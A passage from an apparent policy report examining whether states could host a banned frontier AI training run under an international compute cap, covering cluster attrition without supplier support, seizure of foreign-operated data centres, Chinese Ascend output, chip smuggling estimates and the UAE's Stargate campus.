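Over the following months the host would use up its spare parts and miss updates. Training hardware is new and needs frequent bug fixes, security patches and firmware updates, as *TrainMover* (2024) explains. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it stopped the job 47 times in 54 days for planned work such as firmware upgrades and configuration changes, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Some of that work needs no supplier. But *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 chips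 in which a firmware bug caused a growing number of storage drives to fail. Without a fix from the drive maker, a host would have to write its own or find different drives. Missing security patches would also make it easier for other governments to sabotage the cluster over the internet, though the host could take the cluster offline.

### How fast a cluster would shrink

The remaining chips can be estimated from a monthly loss rate. If a cluster starts with 100,000 and loses a fraction *m* each month, then after *t* months it has:

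100,000 × (1 − *m*)^*t*

Nobody has published the loss rate of a frontier-scale cluster whose suppliers withdrew, so it has to be inferred from failures in clusters with normal support. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, and problems with the GPUs, the chips that do the training, caused about 246 of them (58.7%). If each of those problems had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost 0.87% of its chips per month.

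The 32,000-chip job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and hardware caused 78% of them. With the usual eight chips per server, these hardware failures would remove 0.68% of chips a month if each disabled one chip, or 5.5% if each disabled the whole server. IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month on its clusters, and many cases needed repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026).

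| Assumption | Monthly loss | Chips left after one year | Chips left after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000-chip job, each hardware interruption costs one chip | 0.68% | 92,000 | 85,000 |
| Llama 3, each GPU interruption costs one chip | 0.87% | 90,000 | 81,000 |
| IBM's low rate, nothing repaired | 2% | 78,000 | 62,000 |
| IBM's high rate, nothing repaired | 5% | 54,000 | 29,000 |
| 32,000-chip job, each hardware interruption costs a server | 5.5% | 51,000 | 26,000 |

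The first and last rows use the same failures and differ only in whether technicians can repair broken servers with working parts from other broken servers. A workshop that can do this saves nearly 60,000 chips over two years.

Most of these assumptions are pessimistic, because many interruptions do no lasting damage. In the 32,000-chip job, 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors came from seven servers. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of 504 chips, also notes that operators remove servers for poor performance or as a precaution, so a removed server may not be broken. The network should last longer than the chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports Alibaba's finding that 0.051% of the switches connecting its servers had critical errors or crashed each month, or about 1.2% over two years.

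Even in the case shown in the last row, the shrinking cluster would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in two years at 35% of rated speed, six times the largest published estimate for a single model as of 2025. A full cluster would finish a single run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 66 days, so even these losses would not delay it much. They would delay a slower run more. With 20,000 chips, the same run would take about 11 months with no failures and about 17 months at a loss of 5.5% a month.

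Failures also waste time on the chips that survive. Training a large model requires thousands of chips working in step, so one fault can stop them all until the job restarts from a saved copy. *From Detection to Recovery* cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure about every 30 minutes, and scaling up Meta's rate gives the same figure. The team behind the 32,000-chip job still kept 95 to 97% of its training time. During Meta's earlier training of OPT-175B on 992 chips, failures took up 56% of the time, according to *ReviveMoE*. A host that lost as much time would need about 150 days instead of 66. Its engineers' skill at recovering from faults could therefore matter more than the number of dead chips.

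A host that expected a cut-off could buy extra hardware beforehand. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projects, from two and a half years of error data on an American research system, that larger systems would need 5 to 20% spare capacity to absorb failures. This estimate assumes that broken machines return to service after repair, so a host without suppliers would need more.

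The cluster would also fall behind everyone else's. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, or sixfold over two years. The gap would matter if other states were racing to scale up, but not if a fixed cap limited them.

### Whether a host could take over a foreign operator's site

A government could seize a data center on its territory that holds someone else's chips, possibly without using soldiers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that local law may let a host compel companies to disclose data or change their operations, and that host states could gain leverage as the American AI industry comes to depend on foreign sites.

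The operator could resist from abroad by canceling accounts, erasing the software that assigns work to the chips, and destroying the encryption keys needed to read stored models and data. Each server also has a small management computer that can switch the machine off or replace its firmware, and an operator that controlled these computers could do more lasting damage. To prevent this, the host would have to cut the site's internet connection before the operator acted. It would then have to persuade or force local staff to cooperate.

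Much would depend on the type of chip. Nvidia sells to many customers and publishes much of its software, so capable engineers could probably wipe the servers and set them up again if the firmware still worked. Google's own chips would be harder to use, because Google maintains much of their software and few outsiders have run them at scale. Those chips make up nearly 4 million of the 5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch attributes to Google.

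A host might also move the hardware. Brookings considers Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips portable enough to smuggle, and a government with its own trucks could move them more easily than a smuggler could. But the move would take time, and the host would need other buildings with enough power and cooling.

Keeping a seized site running could be harder than capturing it. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East, and fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. According to Brookings, disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Under the draft treaty's "Protective Actions", a state could attack that equipment to stop a forbidden run, without damaging the chips.

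### What the public evidence leaves open

The failure rates above come mostly from chips older than the GB300. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that the A100 runs 3.2 times as long between memory errors as the newer H100, while *TrainMover* cites a finding that the H100 runs twice as long as the A100 between failures of all kinds. Both could be right because they measure different things, but they show no clear trend to extend to newer hardware. GB300s usually come in racks of 72 with shared cooling and connections, so one fault might idle more than the eight chips assumed in the table.

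Outsiders rarely know how many spare parts a data centre has, how much of the repair work its local staff can do, or what the contract says about a cut-off. They also do not know exactly what operators and manufacturers can disable remotely. Companies have good reason to keep that secret, since a government that knew could prepare for it, but the secrecy leaves the parties to an agreement unsure whether a foreign operator could shut down a seized cluster.

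## Whether China or smuggling could supply the chips

A host that lost its suppliers would want replacement chips, and a state without a cluster would need its first ones. Chinese factories and smugglers could provide them without the supplier states' consent. The benchmark for both sources is the 200 MW site described earlier, whose 100,000 GB300s are equivalent to 250,000 H100s and could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 66 days.

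### How much China makes

Huawei designs most of China's domestic AI chips, sold as Ascend. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Each Ascend is also much weaker, so Huawei's expected output is 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million, or just under 4%. Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese production, which implies roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents for all Chinese designers.

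*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) still puts the gap between the two companies at about 25-fold after Huawei brought forward its next chips in September. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping American export controls, but its assumptions are generous to Huawei. It finds that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, it would reach only 4% and then 2% of Nvidia's computing power.

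China's big data centres are small by American standards. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest in the country. It estimates the campus's power use from the number of cooling units visible in satellite images, and infers from Huawei's sales which chips are inside. The resulting estimate is about 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000), which is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

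Horinger has enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power of its computing equipment at 170 MW, not far below that of the yardstick site, which would have three times the compute. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* attributes the shortfall in compute to chips and cites an estimate that Nvidia's newest are about 2.5 times as efficient. At 35% of its rated speed, Horinger would need about 204 days for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so China could match the largest published training run of 2025, though slowly, at a single site of its own.

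### What holds Chinese output down

Memory currently limits Chinese chip production the most. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share this year. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends contain Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000, which Huawei designed for one stage of running finished models, use a slower kind.

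Epoch expects Huawei to make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it uses only Chinese memory. Nvidia would make nearly a hundred million that year, so Huawei's share would fall to about 1%. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply, which Epoch considers implausible, its share would still be 11%.

China's processors also lag behind. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of the country, so SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does roughly half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Huawei tries to make up for this by linking more chips at high speed, 384 in its current system and up to 8,192 in the next. Epoch thinks Huawei competes best in this area, but Huawei has not published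 the figures needed to judge the larger system.

Software could matter even more to a foreign buyer. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. A haven with less experience would probably need Huawei's engineers on site for months.

### Whether China would spare any

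Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that the company could not meet demand even in China and did not plan a large international expansion. According to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*, he added that Huawei supplies limited volumes to certain countries where demand is especially strong. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, took this to mean that Nvidia and AMD need not worry about Huawei in other markets. A few weeks earlier, Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported that Huawei's previous flagship chip had sold out.

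China also uses many chips from other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that Chinese users have access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and machines they rent abroad. It expects 8.8 million in 2027, about 65% of them American designs, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. China is short of compute, so exporting chips would reduce a supply it needs itself.

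In the base case, China is a party to the agreement and stops exports. A haven would have only the Huawei Ascend chips it had already bought, without Huawei's engineers to keep them working. But a cap on training would reduce China's own demand for training chips, and some of the unused chips could be smuggled abroad. Inspectors would have to track Huawei's output as carefully as Nvidia's.

Even a small supply of chips could be enough to exceed a low cap on training compute. Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910Cs has about as much computing power as 290 H100s. At 35% of its rated speed, one system would take about 113 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold at which the draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training. Thirteen systems would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in less than 90 days. If the parties chose a cap that low, they would need a record of every Ascend system that Huawei had sold abroad before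 the agreement.

If China stayed outside the agreement, its government could choose to equip a haven regardless of what Chinese companies wanted. A site of 250,000 H100-equivalents would take 28% of Huawei's output for 2026, and few of those chips are suited to training. Xu expects many Chinese developers to start training next year on the Ascend 950DT, the version with fast memory. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 of these in 2026, equivalent to only 160,000 H100s. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, one site would still take a quarter of its output in 2028.

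That constraint may not last. Epoch calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories. A site of the same size would then use about 2% of a year's production, and China could equip several havens while taking few chips from its own developers.

China's reasons for supplying a haven are less clear than its future capacity to do so. If China were outside the agreement, it could train at home, though it might still equip an ally to gain influence or to keep a risky project at a distance. Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, reports Xu's view that Chinese laboratories cannot yet perceive the risks American ones describe and should build faster. His company would sell them the chips, and the government may see it differently. Xu also said that China could not accept a future in which others decide whether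 to sell it chips, but a haven that relied on Ascends would depend on China in the same way.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The best evidence on smuggling concerns chips going into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into the country through the end of 2025, within the range of 290,000 to 1.6 million mentioned earlier. That is about a third of China's total compute and about 3% of the world's.

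Epoch estimated the flow of smuggled chips at both ends. For the export side, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations described as leaving legal channels, which came to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure because some claims may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the trade and scaled the figure up to a median of 530,000.

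For the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). After allowing for buyers who bypass dealers, Epoch arrived at a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

The two methods give similar answers, as they should, because every smuggled chip has to leave a legal channel and then reach a user in China. But each range spans roughly a factor of ten, so they could easily overlap by chance, and the methods share some evidence because several cases appear in both. ChinaTalk's lower estimate of 452,000 is not an independent check either, because it extends work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch's count of dealers draws on the same work.

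Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. In the first, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of servers reached China. The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. According to press reports, Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch counts the difference as 111,000 H100-equivalents but treats this evidence as weaker than an indictment, because the missing chips may not be in China.

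C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. It also documented 50 shipments of restricted chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth about $13.4 million, or about 430 H100s at $31,000 each. C4ADS counted only chips named in the records it could find and says its figures almost certainly understate the trade. Still, getting from a few hundred traceable chips to 660,000 depends on two big cases and a guess about how much investigators missed.

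Epoch AI found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade. That would amount to about 100,000 H100-equivalents at $31,000 each, or 180,000 at the $18,000 implied by the Supermicro case. Some of the gap may not reflect smuggling, because customs services can assign the same goods to different countries when they travel through a third port. Some of it may also come from the same machines as in the other cases, so it can't simply be added to the 660,000.

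The table shows how long each of these quantities of chips would take to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the chips ran in one cluster at 35% of their rated speed.

| Quantity | H100-equivalents | Days for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Yardstick site of 200 MW | 250,000 | 66 |
| Smuggled into China through 2025, Epoch AI's median | 660,000 | 25 |
| Low end of Epoch AI's range | 290,000 | 57 |
| Supermicro allegations | 141,000 | 117 |
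| Malaysian trade gap | 100,000 to 180,000 | 92 to 165 |
| Chips missing at Megaspeed | 111,000 | 149 |
| Horinger in late 2026 | 81,000 | 204 |

### Whether a smaller buyer could gather as many

The median estimate would fill more than two and a half 200 MW sites, and even the low estimate would fill one. Smuggling enough chips for one site would take a small and shrinking share of world production. A site needs about 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output, and would need only 0.25% of its 2028 output if Nvidia makes nearly 100 million H100-equivalents that year, as Epoch projects.

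China's smugglers had advantages that few other states could offer. They sold to many companies in a huge market where reselling controlled chips is not a crime. Reporters found some 70 to 100 dealers, and the largest single order that one of them described to The New York Times was for 2,000 chips. A haven would be a single buyer that needed 100,000 of the newest chips, or 50 orders of that size. Epoch puts smuggled chips at 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, so if the chips alone would ordinarily cost $8 billion, smuggled ones could cost $12 billion to $16 billion. A wealthy state could afford this, but a poor one under sanctions probably couldn't.

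Secrecy would also be harder to keep. If investigators had a one in four chance of noticing each large shipment, in line with Epoch's assumption about the trade as a whole, a buyer that needed ten shipments would have about a one in eighteen chance of avoiding notice. In practice the chances are linked, because the arrest of one supplier can expose all its earlier deliveries.

But noticing a shipment is easier than stopping it. If investigators discover one a year later, the buyer already has the chips, and a government that controls its own customs service has no reason to return them. Late discovery would still be useful to the parties, because they would learn where a run might take place and might have months before it finished.

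An agreement would give Chinese police a reason to pursue chip smugglers if China were a party, and a register of chips would make missing ones easier to spot. But prices would rise, and so would the profit from each smuggled chip. Most states can now import advanced chips without an American licence, so they would not need smugglers before an agreement. A government that planned ahead would find it cheaper to buy legally while it could.

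If the cap were very low, the parties would have to stop nearly every shipment. In June 2026 Malaysian customs seized 72 servers worth about $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's main airport (The Next Web, *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export*, 2026). If each server held the usual eight chips, and the chips were at least as fast as H100s, the shipment could have exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP in under two months.

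### Whether scattered chips can serve one large run

The 660,000 figure is a national total, covering chips spread across many companies and buildings. The chips in a large training run must work in step, and even within a well-designed data centre the bandwidth between them falls quickly with distance. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others in its rack, but only about 100 to chips in other racks.

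A government that smuggled chips for itself could bring them together in one place, which Chinese companies competing with one another had no reason to do. It would still have to build a cluster from whatever chips it could get. Epoch estimates that most chips smuggled in 2024 were of the H100 generation or its close successor, while about half of those smuggled in 2025 were newer and about 2.5 times as fast. A haven with 50,000 of each would nominally have the equivalent of 175,000 H100s. If every chip received the same share of the work, the fast ones would wait for the slow ones, and the cluster would perform like 100,000 H100s. Skilled engineers could recover much of the loss by giving faster chips more to do. Smugglers would also have to supply thousands of fast switches and cables, and the cluster would have no manufacturer's support.

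Scattered chips have other uses that need much less communication. Developers can run copies of a finished model on separate machines, and during post-training they can run those copies on practice problems and collect only the results. A state with poorly connected chips could therefore download an existing open model and improve it, even if it could never train one of that size from scratch. A cap that counted only pre-training would not cover this.

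## The United Arab Emirates

People who ask where a forbidden training run might go usually name the United Arab Emirates (UAE) first. The country can import advanced chips legally. Washington approved a large sale in late 2025, and since July 2026 the UAE's government and a short list of companies have been able to import them without a licence. The UAE is a federation of seven monarchies on the Gulf, led by Abu Dhabi, which holds most of the oil. Abu Dhabi also has money, electricity, a national AI programme and a campus where American companies are helping to build one of the largest AI clusters outside the United States.

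### Stargate UAE and who controls it

During Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments announced the UAE-US AI Campus, with 5 GW of data centres on about 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. The first part is a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, after the US data-centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The cluster will cost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates $37.9 billion and expects the full gigawatt around January 2028. The Emirati developer, G42, said in October 2025 that it would need three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025).

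Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Its subsidiary Khazna is constructing the buildings. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster with Nvidia's GB300 systems, according to TechGist Africa's *G42’s Stargate UAE*. Epoch thinks G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them. If so, American companies would control access to Emirati hardware on Emirati land. Other firms may join later. In 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and the chip designers AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025).

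The first phase is 200 MW. Epoch expects it to hold about 253,000 H100-equivalents and cost $7.6 billion, so it would be almost exactly the size of the 200 MW site used as a benchmark for Chinese and smuggled chips. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing Reuters, gave an early figure of about 100,000 chips for the whole gigawatt, but that fits only the first phase, because 100,000 GB300s draw about 200 MW. Epoch assumes the remaining 800 MW will use newer chips that do more computation per watt.

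The table compares these plans with the 35,000 GB300s that the US government approved for G42 in 2025. Its figures are based on chips running continuously all year at 35% of their rated speed.

| Stage | H100-equivalents | Electricity per year | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Days for 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42's 2025 approval | 87,500 | 0.6 TWh | 189 | 1,890 |
| First phase, 200 MW | 253,000 | 1.8 TWh | 65 | 650 |
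| Full cluster, 1 GW | 2,021,000 | 8.8 TWh | 8 | 82 |

The full cluster could therefore complete a run of the size expected for early 2027 in under three months, but it will not be finished by then. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in early 2028, and one would take the finished cluster more than thirteen months. Without limits on training, the cluster would be a large site but not a leading one. If the parties had capped training runs at their 2025 or 2026 size, it could complete several runs a year above that limit.

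### Whether the first phase is running

At a conference in December 2025, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads the state investment company Mubadala, promised the first 200 MW for the third quarter of 2026 and said that more than 5,000 people were working on the site (The National, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). In September 2026, Reuters still described the phase as due in 2026, and OpenAI said only that it was making "good progress". The quarter ended without an announcement.

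On 23 November Epoch AI listed the site as under construction, with no computing power in use. It forecast that two buildings would be operating from 1 December. The latest satellite image used for the forecast dates from November 2025, when both buildings were partly complete. Epoch based the forecast on a comparison with a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman, which had been delayed by more than a year and was then due in December 2026. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind that one but were going up faster.

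Suppliers have delivered a first batch of the chips, according to an Emirati statement made a year after Trump's visit and reported in Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026) describes a government pilot that already uses OpenAI models on chips in Emirati data centres. The pilot's chips could be outside the 5GW campus, however, since Sky News Arabia (2026) cites a count of 12 data centres in operation and 9 under construction in the country on 1 December.

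In Gulf News' *Pioneering AI*, published a day later, the founder of an AI company praised Stargate UAE as proof of the country's speed, but nobody in the article claimed that it was running. For now, the 200 MW count as announced capacity. Some of the chips may already be in racks for testing, in which case full operation could be weeks away.

### Electricity

The UAE uses about 173 TWh of electricity a year, an average of nearly 20 GW. The first phase of Stargate UAE would increase that by 1%, and the full gigawatt would increase it by 5%. A 5 GW campus running constantly would need about 44 TWh a year, a quarter of today's consumption. Zanon (2026) gives the same share in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The country's four nuclear reactors at Barakah generate about 40 TWh a year. Cooling in a desert climate would add to the campus's demand if the planned 5 GW covers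 only the computing equipment.

Emirati utilities are adding capacity to meet this growth. Khaleej Times' *Taweelah C* (2026) reports that investors have completed the financing of a 2.6 GW gas plant in Abu Dhabi, which should open in 2029. The state buyer of electricity expects solar capacity to reach 15.5 GW by 2030 and more than 35 GW by 2035, with gas plants supplying power at night. Taweelah C could supply Stargate UAE twice over and will cost 7.76 billion dirhams (about $2.1 billion), less than a tenth of the cost of the cluster.

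For power, timing matters more than price. A plant that opens in 2029 cannot serve a cluster that opens in 2028, but the country could probably find 1 GW elsewhere because that is a small share of its grid. A UAE outside the agreement could therefore power a training run of today's frontier scale almost at once, though the rest of the campus would have to wait for new plants.

### MGX, Falcon and K2

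Abu Dhabi created the investment fund MGX in 2024, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, to buy into AI companies and infrastructure. MGX's holdings include OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to EnterpriseAM, a regional business newsletter. MGX was one of the lead investors in Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. Gulf funds are also discussing taking part in a new OpenAI round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026).

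These stakes show that a lack of money would not stop the UAE, since the chips for the first phase cost less than several of the funding rounds its funds have joined. The stakes do not give Abu Dhabi a model, because a small shareholder has no right to a company's weights or methods. No Gulf investor holds 5% of Anthropic, the share at which the company would have to name it in its October filing for a stock market listing. A cap would reduce the value of the shares if investors had paid for the prospect of much stronger models.

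The state's own models are a better guide to what it could train alone. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, has published a series of open models called Falcon since 2023. The largest, Falcon 180B, has 180 billion weights, and the institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations for each weight and token, which gives:

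6 × 1.8 × 10¹¹ × 3.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Three years ago, an Emirati institute trained a model with almost four times the computation at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. It used up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. The run was still about 130 times smaller than the largest published estimate for a training run as of 2025, and the institute has not shown that it can keep 100,000 chips working together.

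K2 Think, by contrast, started as an open model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which Abu Dhabi founded in 2019, and G42 trained it further in reasoning and released it in September 2025. (The Chinese model Kimi K2 is unrelated.) A later version uses a larger base model that the university trained itself. G42 and the university had also built Jais, an Arabic model. If the UAE were outside the agreement, it could repeat the method of the first K2 Think with any strong open model, using far fewer chips than it would need to train a new frontier model.

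### The July 2026 rule

BIS, the American export control bureau, sorts countries into lettered groups that determine which goods exporters can ship without a licence. The UAE used to be in two groups for countries of concern, D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missile technology). On 10 July, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) moved it from both to Country Group A:5, alongside close American allies.

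Joining Country Group A:5 changes less for the UAE's chip imports than it appears to. BIS does not currently enforce its chip licence requirement for most buyers in other A:5 countries, but it kept the requirement for the UAE, with exemptions for a list of buyers. *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026) makes the same point in response to press reports that described the whole country as licence-free.

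Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, are on the list, and their exemption has no end date. It does not cover state-owned companies or the agencies' contractors. The American companies Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries, also have an open-ended exemption. They can import some other controlled equipment for their data centres too, such as thermal imaging cameras. MGX is not on the list, but BIS says it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving the fund.

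G42 and its cloud computing business, Core42, are exempt only until 6 April 2027. If they do not "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their status. BIS does not define the phrase. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that it might mean a headquarters in the United States, an American parent or a change of shareholders. She expects Abu Dhabi to keep the status without restructuring the companies. Core42 has been expanding in the United States, where it is enlarging a data centre in New York from 18 to 60 MW.

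A sale is exempt only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list, so G42 could not use its exemption to equip a data centre for an unlisted customer. Any other company can ask BIS for approval, and the Commerce Secretary must consult the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser and decide within 30 days. American restrictions on particular uses and users still apply, including the November limits on serving Chinese customers.

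BIS set no limit on how many chips a listed buyer may import or on the size of the models it may train. Before July, Epoch read the reported export deals as allowing G42, Oracle or both to buy about 100,000 top chips a year. At that rate, it would have taken five years to fill a gigawatt of capacity with GB300s.

The exemption for government agencies would be the most useful one to a government that planned to train outside an agreement. A ministry could order 100,000 GB300s for about $8 billion and own them directly, without an American operator. No public evidence suggests that any ministry has done so, and Nvidia and American officials would notice an order of that size. But the July rule allows such an order, so they would have to refuse it as a matter of policy.

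The April deadline could instead shift control toward the United States. If G42 became an American company, Washington would have authority over the owner of the Stargate chips as well as their operators. An Emirati order to use the chips for a forbidden training run would then amount to expropriating a foreign company.

### What Abu Dhabi gave in return

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to the Reuters report. Park says that G42 has given up its links with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. BIS lists other reasons for the July rule, including the UAE's help in the American campaign against Iran and its status since 2024 as a Major Defense Partner. It also mentions more than $1 trillion of Emirati direct investment in the United States, a figure that probably includes pledges.

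The UAE's break with China is mostly limited to AI. China is the UAE's largest trading partner, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. The state funds Mubadala and ADIA still invest in China. A Chinese company is building Taweelah C, and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China is one of the project's lenders.

An Emirati investment company bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, in a $500 million deal. American critics suspect that the purchase was also a payment for access to chips, and Democratic members of Congress have asked whether it influenced the chip approvals. If it did, Emirati access depends partly on one administration. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts that a change in Congress would end that access, because American cloud companies and the Gulf now depend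 on each other.

### The war with Iran

In February 2026 the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, which responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March Iran damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards justified the Bahrain strike by claiming that the data centre had provided intelligence to the American military. In September Amazon said that it could not restore data and services that customers had kept in only one of its Emirati zones.

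In April the Iranian armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its unpublished location on a map. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked. Iran did not carry out the threat, but a site near a military target is a poor place for a cluster worth tens of billions of dollars and for a training run that takes months. Destroyed transformers and cooling plants could take months to replace.

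By September Emirati officials were revising the plan, six people told Reuters. The first phase would go ahead at the original site with added protection, and the remaining capacity would probably be spread over several sites. Officials were considering underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains in the north and east. They were also planning interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and spare power and cooling systems. Reuters could not establish how close they were to a decision, and G42 said that work was "progressing as planned". Security consultants quoted by EnterpriseAM estimated the cost of advanced protection at up to 5% of construction costs. On the full $30 billion, that would be at most $1.5 billion.

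Dispersal would slow large training runs somewhat. Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion weights and exchange 16-bit corrections after every batch. Each site has to send 2 terabytes, which takes 1.6 seconds over a fibre link that carries 10 terabits a second. If a batch takes 20 seconds, the exchange adds about 8% even if the chips sit idle during it, and a 65-day run becomes one of about 70 days. The signal takes a few thousandths of a second to travel the roughly 250 kilometres from Abu Dhabi to the eastern mountains. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, so engineers who know the method can make it work. More sites would need more links and produce more faults to manage.

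Each site in the new network could also be large enough to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP alone, so spreading compute across sites would hardly slow a run of that size. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days would need about eight such sites together.

The same measures would make an agreement harder to enforce. Interceptors and buried halls meant to stop Iranian drones would also protect a haven from the "Protective Actions" in the draft treaty, and spreading out the sites would force an attacker to strike many places instead of one. Satellite images would show less, though underground data centres would still have to release their heat somewhere. But the UAE would buy most of its air defences from the United States, which could withhold interceptors and spare parts.

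### Outside the agreement with American consent

If the United States also stayed out of the agreement, the UAE's position would barely change. Chips would continue to arrive, and OpenAI could train in Abu Dhabi whatever it was willing to train in Texas. But OpenAI would have little reason to choose Abu Dhabi first, because the first phase of the site there would have about a fifth of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee and, unlike American sites, would be at risk from Iranian missiles. The UAE would add to American computing capacity, which could matter if American companies ran short of electricity.

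The case is harder if the United States signs and lets the UAE stay out. If the agreement covered only the parties' own territory, an American company could run training in Abu Dhabi that was banned at home. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tries to prevent this by forbidding parties to fund or supply banned research anywhere. Even under weaker wording, the arrangement would be hard to hide, because the campus and the companies using it are well known.

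China would probably treat a large training run in the UAE as an American run, and could respond by leaving the agreement or setting up a partner of its own. The United States would then lose the limit on Chinese training in exchange for a model it could have trained at home. The arrangement makes more sense for a US administration that signed under pressure and wants a way around its promise, or that thinks China is already cheating. It faces fewer technical obstacles than any other way the UAE could become a haven.

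### Outside the agreement against American wishes

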